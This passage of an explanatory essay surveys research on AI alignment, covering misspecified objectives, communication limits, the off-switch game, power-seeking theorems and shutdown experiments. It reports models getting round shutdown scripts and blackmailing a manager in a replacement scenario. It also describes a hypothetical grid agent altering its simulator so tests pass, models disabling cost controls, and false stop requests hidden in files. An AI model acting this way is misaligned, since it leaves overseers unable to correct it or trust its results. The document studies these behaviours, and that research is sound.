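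Neth's condition also makes the theorem easier to apply to particular cases, because one has to ask whether the omitted goods are in reasonable shape now and whether losing them entirely would outweigh any gain in the rest. The floor still determines how large the loss can be. An owner who keeps cash in a safe can lose only that cash, but if his bottle factory can borrow in his name, he can end up deep in debt.

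### When the result fails

The result needs scarcity, an omitted good that matters enough, and an optimiser strong enough to keep going. Each of these can be absent.

Without scarcity, the agent has no reason to take anything from *b*. The owner of the bottle factory was in this position as long as customers would buy every bottle. Omitting a good may also do no harm because the good matters too little. If the true value were 2*a* + *b*, the best split would put all ten units into *a*, and a proxy that ignored *b* would lead to the same split.

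An agent may also stop early, or *satisfice*, by accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An agent that stops as soon as √*a* reaches 2.2 ends with *a* at 4.84 and a true value of 4.47, almost the maximum. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and an agent that stops at 3 ends with *a* at 9 and a true value of 4, which is worse than the start. The instruction must also tell the agent to stop as soon as it reaches the threshold, because a split of ten and zero would satisfy either one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises a flawed objective.

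Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. In the first, the agent must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. In the square-root example, though, all ten units are already in use, so an agent that may not change *b* can do nothing. It is also hard to build an agent that preserves many attributes nobody has specified.

In the second remedy, the principal regularly checks the state of the world and either gives the agent a new objective or switches it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can guarantee improvement under further assumptions: the agent does not destroy a good omitted from the objective for a negligible gain, change the world too fast for the principal to react, or interfere with her ability to change the objective. If she also combines the two remedies and chooses the right attributes at each step, the process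 converges on the best possible state.

Neth objects that to choose the right attributes, the principal must know how much each one currently matters, although she adopted a proxy because she couldn't measure such things. Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", requires her only to notice whether things are getting better or worse, and to stop the agent when they get worse. In the example, a principal who checks after every unit will see the true value rise until *a* is 5 and fall by 0.02 when *a* reaches 6. She stops there, having lost very little. If the agent moves eight units between checks, *a* has already reached 10 when she first looks. This is the danger Wiener warned about, of machines that act faster than their users can follow. It makes goal-setting depend on control, because a principal can tolerate a poor objective if she can correct the agent in time.

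### Contracts have gaps too

Most people who work for others know a good deal about what their employers want beyond what the contract mentions. An agent that knows its principal's wishes only through a proxy lacks this knowledge. For this reason, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI objectives with contracts.

In theory, a *complete* contract specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are never complete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that most of the reasons also apply to AI. People can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee costs money. Courts can't verify some of the things people care about, just as developers have no known way to turn some of them into a reward. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather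 decide then. On this account, a gap in an objective is often a sensible choice, and better drafting would not remove it.

In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns a path while the room is empty, and then someone puts a vase in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, even though the contract doesn't cover vases either.

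The worker does this because her contract contains implied terms. A court might make her pay for the vase. She might lose her job or her reputation, and she would probably feel guilty or incompetent. These terms come from law and from the norms of the people around her, and she can predict them without having read them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the objective.

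They also don't think developers could solve the problem by giving the robot a list of norms, because the list would be as hard to complete as the contract. For example, nobody cares about a broken vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, but the patients might care if the vase is sacred to them. The robot would need a general ability to predict what a community will condemn, and it would need to count that condemnation against an action.

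Incomplete contracting supports the general claim because it shows that objectives have gaps even when lawyers draft them for human agents. It also limits the claim, since a gap need not lead to harm. The theorem about incomplete objectives assumes an agent that fills no gaps, but the worker who walks around the vase fills one. So we can't infer from the theorem alone that she or a language model will behave like the robot. We have to find out what guides each of them besides the stated objective.

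Language models learn from text full of implied terms, so a current model, unlike the box-carrying robot, will usually infer that its user wants the vase intact. This provides much of the first thing that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for, the ability to predict what people would condemn. Whether a model gives that prediction enough weight when ignoring it would earn a higher score depends on its training, and reward hacking shows that current models sometimes don't.

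People do not always give enough weight to the intention behind a stated objective. Those who bred rats in Hanoi to collect a bounty lived among laws, neighbours and norms, and they can hardly have thought that the city wanted more rats. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo later opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets.

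## Communication: how much information about the goal must reach the agent

The Wells Fargo employees knew that the bank wanted real customers. An agent that starts out knowing less about what its principal wants depends on the principal to tell it. The problem of communication is how to give the agent enough of this information, through instructions, examples or a background the two already share.

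We can measure in bits how much information about the goal the agent needs. Suppose a principal has one of 1,024 wishes, and the agent thinks them all equally likely. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question gives the agent one bit and halves the list, so identifying the wish takes ten bits. If only six bits arrive, 16 candidates remain, and the agent has to guess among them. If shared background has already ruled out all but 32 wishes, five bits are enough. A foreman who has worked for the owner for years starts with a shorter list, so the owner can give him a shorter order. The number of bits depends on the length of the list, so a foreman and a machine that start with the same list need the same number.

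### A minimum length for the message

Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy use this kind of counting in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* to work out how much a designer must tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. An objective that rewards an agent for copying what people do is not consequentialist, and their results don't cover it.

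In the model, the *true reward* r\* assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the designer wants it. Nobody can write r\* down in full, so the designer gives the agent a *proxy reward* r̂. The agent learns how its environment works and adopts the policy, or complete plan of behaviour, with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must supply the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

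Suppose the designer's message is *k* bits long, and everything the proxy reflects about r\* comes from that message. Then

k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

where I(r\*; r̂), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward. The reason is simple: *k* binary digits can't carry more than *k* bits, and no later processing can add information about r\* that the message lacked. If the length of the message may vary with its content, the average can be slightly lower. For 1,000 bits of mutual information, it must be at least about 989. The bound applies equally to a hand-written scoring rule, a written list of principles and a large set of human ratings.

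### Worse than flailing

The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot whose controlling network has random settings will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀, the best expected true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve, roughly represents the designer's position before deploying any AI.

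An *uninformed reward* also contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, but here a highly capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot that maximises some random function of its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. The best expected true reward from such optimisation is V̄, and σ̄ measures how much the result varies. Marklund and his co-authors have in mind cases where both are close to zero and V₀ is much higher.

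A catastrophe is then an expected true reward below a safety threshold V†, which can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. An agent can be catastrophic by this definition without killing anyone, but it must do worse than the best uninformed policy.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests, notices that most outages are protective shutdowns. It loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a large blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

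### The main theorem

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/*p*) × *d*(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that an agent which knows its environment can produce that outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments. The other factor is a standard measure of the gap between two probabilities:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = *x* log₂(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log₂((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*))

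A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0), and one in 1,024 is safe. If the designer wants a safe outcome almost every time, *d* is about ten bits, the number needed to specify one safe outcome. But that outcome may turn out to be impossible. Suppose only one outcome in 100 is attainable. We can picture 100 long lists of outcomes, only one of which the agent will later find to be attainable. The proxy must rank a safe outcome first on every list, which takes about 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits. A designer who accepts a safe outcome half the time still needs about 400 bits.

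The theorem has two main conditions. What the designer wants must be independent of what the environment makes possible, and the rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. The second condition is very strong, because it means an agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad has learned nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad.

A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known groups. Everything in a group has the same value, but nothing the agent learns about one group applies to another. The result now depends on the attainability of a group rather than of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would often be as low as before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The mother is alive and unhurt" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and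 a capable rescuer could probably reach one of them in many different fires. If *p* is one half, the designer needs only twice the bits needed for a single safe group, instead of millions of times as many. Marklund and colleagues describe their treatment of generalisation as an extreme case and leave a fuller one to future work.

The paper's estimate of the total is also open to question. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a safe plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the theorem requires only enough information to pick out *some* safe outcome. If one record in 1,024 is safe, that takes about ten bits, however long the records are. A billion such outcomes would need ten billion bits, which fit on a memory stick. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe records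 are almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since nearly all possible strings of data are gibberish, but the theorem doesn't establish how rare they are among the broad kinds of future that people care about.

### Holding the agent back, or letting it ask

The paper's third theorem concerns a designer who can send only a few bits. The agent starts from a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and then maximises

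λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the starting mixture)

When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches full optimisation. The theorem is that, for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy containing no more than that many bits gives an expected true reward above V₀ for some λ above zero. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof uses a proxy made of a weak copy of the true reward mixed with much stronger random noise. Optimising slightly for such a proxy raises the true reward on average.

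The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law", because the agent does well when its capability is limited by the right amount. But the theorem doesn't specify that amount, or show that one exists for every poor proxy. Doing better than V₀ is also a modest achievement when V₀ corresponds to a robot lying on the floor. Developers already use related methods when they stop training early, or penalise a language model for behaving too differently from how it did before post-training.

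Another way to save bits is to let the agent ask questions. In the example with 100 lists, the designer needed 1,000 bits because she had to give her instructions before the agent knew which list was attainable. If the agent finds that out first and asks only about that list, she needs about ten bits. Employees who ask questions also save their employers from writing long instructions. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy as the agent learns, but leave open when this would avert a catastrophe. It clearly won't if the agent acts before asking.

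### The cost of agreement

Conversation also has a minimum cost. In Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper whose first version appeared in February 2025, *N* agents, some human and some AI, discuss *M* objectives. Each agent knows things that the others don't. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them differ by no more than ε in their estimate of how well each objective is being met. In the worst case, every possible method requires at least on the order of

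M × N² × log₂(1/ε)

bits, where "on the order of" leaves out a constant factor.

Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, lose nothing in transmission and are trying to agree. The bound holds even under these assumptions, so neither greater intelligence nor good faith would let an AI escape it. The formula does not depend on which agents are human, so it also applies to a committee.

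Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bits required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples them. Tightening the tolerance from 1/32 to 1/1,024 only doubles the total. Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode "all human values" and that designers should settle for a small set of objectives. The result is discouraging only for someone who wants agreement on a vast number of separate objectives. With five objectives, two agents and a tolerance of 1/1,024, the formula gives 200 bits, times the unknown constant.

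Real agents have limited computing power, and Nayebi analyses a method in which such agents estimate one another's views by sampling. With two agents, one objective, the same starting beliefs and a tolerance of one half, the formula gives more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is an upper limit on the steps the method might need for agents to agree while appearing to reason perfectly, so it does not show that agreement has to take that long. People also have limited computing power, and they regularly agree on everyday matters.

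Nayebi's more worrying result is that agents learning by sampling can miss rare states that matter a great deal. If a dangerous state has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each random test, a thousand tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in any large enough space of tasks, and recommends concentrating tests where a mistake would do the most harm.

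### When the sender has other interests

Nayebi's agents want to agree, but information about what a principal wants often passes through people who want something else. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in 1982. Their model is known as *cheap talk* because the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it.

Suppose next year's demand for bottles is equally likely to be any number from zero to a million, and only the sales manager knows it. The factory owner wants to make exactly as many bottles as customers will buy. The manager wants to make 120,000 more than that, because he hates turning customers away. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number of bottles made and the number that person prefers.

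If the owner believed exact figures, the manager would add 120,000 to each one, so he can't take them at face value. He can believe a vaguer report, but the most she can credibly tell him is whether demand is below or above 260,000. He then makes 130,000 or 630,000 bottles, the midpoint of the range she reports. When demand is exactly 260,000, she would like him to make 380,000, and both of his choices are 250,000 away from that. She prefers the smaller run when demand is lower and the larger run when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie. Her report conveys about 0.83 bits, regardless of its length.

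Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general formula. If *b* is the difference between what the two parties want, as a fraction of the whole range, the largest number of intervals the sender can credibly distinguish is

−½ + ½ √(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up

This gives seven intervals when *b* is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. When *b* is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so the report carries no information. A more reliable channel would not help. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) explains that messages in this model arrive without error and that information is lost only because interests conflict. Adding noise can even improve the outcome.

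The result holds only under certain conditions, and some of them suggest remedies. The sender must be unable to commit to a reporting rule in advance, which *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) considers realistic for much ordinary conversation. The sender must also lose nothing by lying. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who are worse off when they depart from a private benchmark, such as an accountant's own estimate, and shows that even a small loss can bring communication close to full disclosure. *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports that when the information has several dimensions, a receiver may learn everything from several senders with different biases, however large the biases.

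Actual senders often reveal more than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several experiments in which people did so. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the sender's role to eight language models. Their messages became less informative as the conflict grew, as predicted, but at *b* = 0.12 they still conveyed about 82% of the available information, compared with 18% in the theory's most informative equilibrium. (These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format.) The models typically reported the true figure plus their own bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made little difference. The four reasoning models could work out the strategic report but rarely used it unprompted. When the experimenters told them how many intervals the theory prescribes, they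 named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a simpler learner, an algorithm that adjusts its messages by trial and error according to their payoff. When its interests conflict with the receiver's, its behaviour never settles, because it keeps inflating its reports of low values and the receiver keeps correcting for this. In simulations, both parties did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. A conflict of interest gives a sales manager, a language model and a trial-and-error learner the same incentive to misreport, but how much information is lost depends on which of them is sending.

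### What language models have already read

Language models have already learned from text much of what people want, such as for a vase not to be broken. This is a serious objection to treating communication as the main obstacle, and counting bits helps show how far the objection applies.

In the example with 1,024 wishes, picking out the wish took ten bits, but the shared background had already supplied five of them, so the message needed only the other five. The bound on message length, k ≥ I(r\*; r̂), also still holds if we count the training text as part of the designer's message. The message is then trillions of words long, though the designer didn't have to write the training text. Most of that text has little to do with anyone's wishes, but it is far longer than the ten billion bits in the memory-stick calculation.

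Alternatively, we can treat the text as knowledge the agent started with, and count only what the designer adds. The bound on the designer's message still holds, but the main theorem probably no longer applies, because the rewards of different outcomes are not independent. For example, an agent that has read about blackouts knows that a blackout on Tuesday would be as bad as one on Monday. Either way, the theorem does not show that a designer of language models faces an impossible task.

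Another of Nayebi's bounds shows the effect of shared background. It covers methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents first work towards common starting beliefs. In this bound, the term log₂(1/ε) becomes *D*ν + log₂(1/ε), where *D* is the number of possible states of the world and ν is the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. With a million states and a tolerance of 1/1,024, the sum is 100,010 when ν is 0.1 and 1,010 when ν is 0.001. If training on human text brings a model's starting beliefs closer to people's, ν shrinks and agreement takes less communication. But the sum can't fall below 10, because agents with identical starting beliefs still know different things. For example, old text doesn't contain the number of bottles that this owner can sell next year.

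So the objection refutes the claim that a designer must spell out human values from nothing, but it doesn't show that the agent will act on what it knows. In the theorem about catastrophe, I(r\*; r̂) measures the information in the objective that the agent pursues, and anything else the agent knows has no effect on its choices. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether this describes systems whose training has ended, such as a trained language model.

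A model may need very little further information to act on what it knows, yet training may fail to supply it. Suppose that after reading all its text, a model could come to pursue either what users want or what the people scoring its answers will approve. Choosing between these goals takes one bit of information. When both goals lead to the same answer, the score can't distinguish them, even over a million such cases. The developers need cases in which the goals lead to different answers, and they must score those cases correctly, which is hardest when a wrong answer looks right to the people scoring it.

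## Control: whether an agent can be corrected in time

A principal who has chosen the wrong objective, or failed to convey the right one, can still avoid most of the damage if she corrects the agent soon enough. To do so, she needs a way to change what the agent is doing, and she needs to know that a change is necessary. The owner of the bottle factory, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, could act but lacked the information.

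### Corrections that come too late

Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but he feared that they would often do so only after it had finished its task. A driver, for example, may hit a wall before he can react. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 45 metres in the second and a half that a driver might take to reach the brake. Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

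Wiener also claimed more generally that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Delay alone can cause it. Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 bottles too many, and every month the manager changes the stock by exactly the excess in his latest report. If the report is current, one change removes the excess. If it is a month old, he makes the same cut twice, because his next report still shows the excess he has just removed. The warehouse is then 10,000 bottles short, and the stock keeps swinging between 10,000 too many and 10,000 too few. If the reports are two months old, the swings grow. A manager with month-old reports can prevent the swings by correcting only a quarter of the reported excess each month, but the stock then takes several months to settle.

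The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the manager is a person or a program. Control can also fail when the controller is faster than the process it controls. A program that checks a room's temperature every second, and adds fuel whenever the room is cold, will overheat it if the furnace takes an hour to have any effect. Wiener's example of a slow process was science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. A scientist sees so little of the process that he can hardly tell whether it serves the ends he cares about.

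Cautious correction helps only when the harm grows slowly. It would not help the driver, who would need to brake hard or to have been driving more slowly.

### How many responses a controller needs

A controller who learns of a problem in time may still have too few ways to respond. For example, a ferry pilot might face winds from eight directions with a rudder that has only two settings. At either setting, each wind carries the ferry to a different landing place. The pilot has to use one of the settings for at least four of the winds, so the ferry will have at least four possible landing places. In general, under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Measured in bits, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves at least two bits of variation in the result.

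The pilot must also know which wind is blowing. If he can tell only whether it comes from the north or the south, a rudder with eight settings will help him no more than one with two, because he can make only two choices. Ashby concluded that a regulator can't achieve more than its capacity as a channel of communication allows, which connects his law to Shannon's theorem and Wiener's point about ataxia.

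The law leaves open the possibility that people can control a system more capable than themselves, even if it can do more things than they have responses for. It applies only when different disturbances give different results under any single response. A working off switch breaks this condition because pressing it has the same result whatever the agent was about to do, just as a dropped anchor holds the ferry in every wind. The law also counts all differences between results, including those nobody minds. An editor who can only accept or reject articles can work with writers far more inventive than he is, if he is happy to print any good article.

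The law does imply that supervisors who can only stop an agent or let it continue cannot steer it precisely. This limit matters more where stopping is dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight. Supervisors can gain more responses by using tools or other agents, but then they have to supervise those too. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* criticises the assumption that the machine can adapt without limit while every safeguard is finite, and none of these points support that assumption. If it were true, nobody could ever stop the machine, and research on controlling it would be pointless.

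An off switch is useless once the agent has disabled it. A capable agent might be able to do that, so we also need to know whether it would have a reason to.

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would have an incentive to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human, but it isn't sure how much the action is worth to her.

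Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so a robot on its own does best to switch itself off and get 0. If it defers to a human who knows what is good for her, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The general formula for the gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best choice on its own, is

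gain = min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) )

where *U* is the value of the action, P means probability and E means the average. Here it is the smaller of 6 and 8. With a rational human the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking the human, and it does worse if the human sometimes stops it by mistake. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 but varies the robot's confidence. It assumes that the human misjudges good and bad actions equally often.

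| Robot's probability that the action is good | Best result alone | Result with a reliable human | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human errors. This may be what we want. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the robot acts on its confidence even when that confidence is unjustified, so a robot that is certain and wrong will bypass the human when she most needs to stop it.

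The calculation doesn't depend on what the robot is made of. An employee who wants to serve her employer but isn't sure what he would like has the same reason to ask first. The conditions are demanding, though, because the agent must aim to benefit the principal and treat the principal's decision as evidence of what would do so. If someone presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing from the press and has no reason to wait for that person's decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

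The basic game also leaves out the time that asking takes. If the delay from each question reduced the payoff by 1 unit, the robot in the first row of the table would still ask, but the one that is 99% confident would act alone, because asking would gain only 0.2. An agent that works much faster than its supervisor has this loss at every question, so Wiener's point about time scales also applies here.

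### Self-preservation in systems "of any design"

A robot with some other aim may have a reason to disable its off switch. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Continued operation and resources help with almost any goal, so a system doesn't need a survival instinct to seek them. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A goal that an agent pursues because it helps with other goals is called an *instrumental goal*.

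Omohundro added that these tendencies will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, so his claim is weaker than the phrase "of any design" suggests. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) discusses a design that would counteract them by making shutdown the AI's final goal, which leaves it no reason to keep itself running. Critics worry that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, though Goldstein thinks this problem is not so serious.

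*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the informal argument into a theorem. In its model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a *reward function* assigns each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, one that gets the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of four conditions: switched off, or doing one of three jobs. Four different rewards can be assigned to these conditions in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the robot does best to avoid shutdown in the other 18. With 99 jobs instead of three, avoiding shutdown is best in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half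 of the ways to reassign any given set of rewards. For example, most reward functions would make it optimal for the player in the video game Pac-Man to avoid the ghosts, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

The theorem unrealistically assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, has a perfect policy, and cares about the distant future as much as the present. The last assumption matters a good deal, because if the robot in the example cared only about its next reward, it would compare shutdown with whatever single state came next, and would prefer shutdown half the time.

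The choice to count every order equally matters even more. 18 out of 24 is a proportion of possible reward functions. It is the probability that a robot will avoid shutdown only if every order is equally likely, and developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that developers may find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

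Later work removed the need for a perfect policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves similar results for any agent that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, and for many other decision procedures that a change of goal can redirect towards different outcomes. The fact that real agents make mistakes is therefore not enough to dismiss these results. But the prediction for trained systems is still conditional. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. Whether present models do that is a separate question.

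### Objections from Gallow and Thorstad

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asked what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), he found that rational agents would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and keep more choices open for later. He found no general tendency towards the other instrumental goals on Nick Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the view that superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

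Gallow and Turner disagree less than it may seem, because the robot in Turner's theorem avoids shutdown to keep its choices open. When being switched off would rule out nearly everything an agent could do, the tendency towards more choices that Gallow describes also gives the agent a reason to stay on. Gallow's result still counts against treating self-preservation as a goal that every agent has in every situation.

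In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some AI systems will resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that this supports the much stronger claim needed in arguments about human extinction, that agents will resist shutdown when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe. An agent usually has several goals. Staying on may help it finish a task but conflict with respecting people's wishes, and we can't tell what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the things an agent might want.

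Thorstad illustrates this with his dog. When the dog picks up something foul on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it when Thorstad tells it to. The instruction changes the dog's preference, and Thorstad thinks that formal arguments about shutdown often describe only the preferences an agent has before it is told anything.

Thorstad applies this to *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024), which proves that agents meeting certain innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. One condition is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only because of what happens afterwards. Thorstad answers that an agent which respects people's wishes will care about the interference itself once someone has asked it to stop. Even an agent that doesn't care would learn from an urgent request that carrying on may be dangerous. The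 same reasoning makes deferring worthwhile in the off-switch game.

In another result, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations seen in training. In new situations the agent could then value almost anything, and few of the possible reward functions favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes. Language models also generalise in this way, though imperfectly. This is a strong objection to treating all reward functions as equally likely, and it also applies to Turner's proportions if anyone uses them as probabilities.

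Even if Thorstad's objections are right, much of the concern about control remains. They concern catastrophes that would end or permanently ruin humanity's future, but a coding agent that ignores a stop request can do serious damage far short of that. They also depend on the agent having enough respect for requests, which developers must find a way to instill. Doing so can have drawbacks. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents that collected coins in a small grid world to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. This removed the incentive to prolong a run, but agents trained this way divide their choices evenly between long and short runs, even when the long runs offer far more coins.

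### Whether language models resist shutdown

Experimenters usually test a language model as an agent, with a program that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until that program executes it.

In one of the best-known experiments, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the script and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still got round the script in 2% of runs when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally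 any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Their 2025 post *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which they counted a run as compliant only if the model triggered the shutdown immediately. The model complied in 7% of runs with no warning and 84% with an instruction to allow shutdown. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. Compliance stayed at 100% when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. It was also 100% under the original instructions when the shutdown request came after the maths was finished. The model's written reasoning also suggested that it sometimes mistook the shutdown message for part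 of the puzzle.

These results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in that model, but they fit Omohundro's argument fairly well. The model resisted when shutdown would stop it finishing its task, and complied when the task was done. In the comments on the post, a team member called this "narrow" instrumental convergence, because the model's reason to resist came from the task it had just received. A critic replied that he had been worried about this all along, since almost any long task provides the same reason. The team member answered that if models take their goals from instructions, developers can instruct them to prioritize stopping. This worked in the experiment, but the team did not claim that it would work in general.

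Ambiguous instructions explain some other findings less well. In an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a model read fictional emails revealing that a manager planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models tested blackmailed the manager in some runs, even when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model judges the same upgrade differently when it is the one being replaced and when it is the replacement.

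In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid both unclear instructions and melodramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut, such as disabling cost controls that were about to end a training run. The models took the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure couldn't work, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So the models mostly broke the rules when they could not finish the task otherwise, as we would expect from an instrumental explanation, but most of them did so rarely.

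### Whose request to stop

An agent that stops whenever anyone tells it to is not under its principal's control either. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested both kinds of failure by inserting requests to stop into recorded sessions of software work. In their main experiment of 63,000 tests, the agent could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from its authorised operator. They also ran tests without this check, and others in which they hid a false request in a file or database that the agent was reading. These are the results for one set of tasks, called Terminal-Bench 2:

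| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
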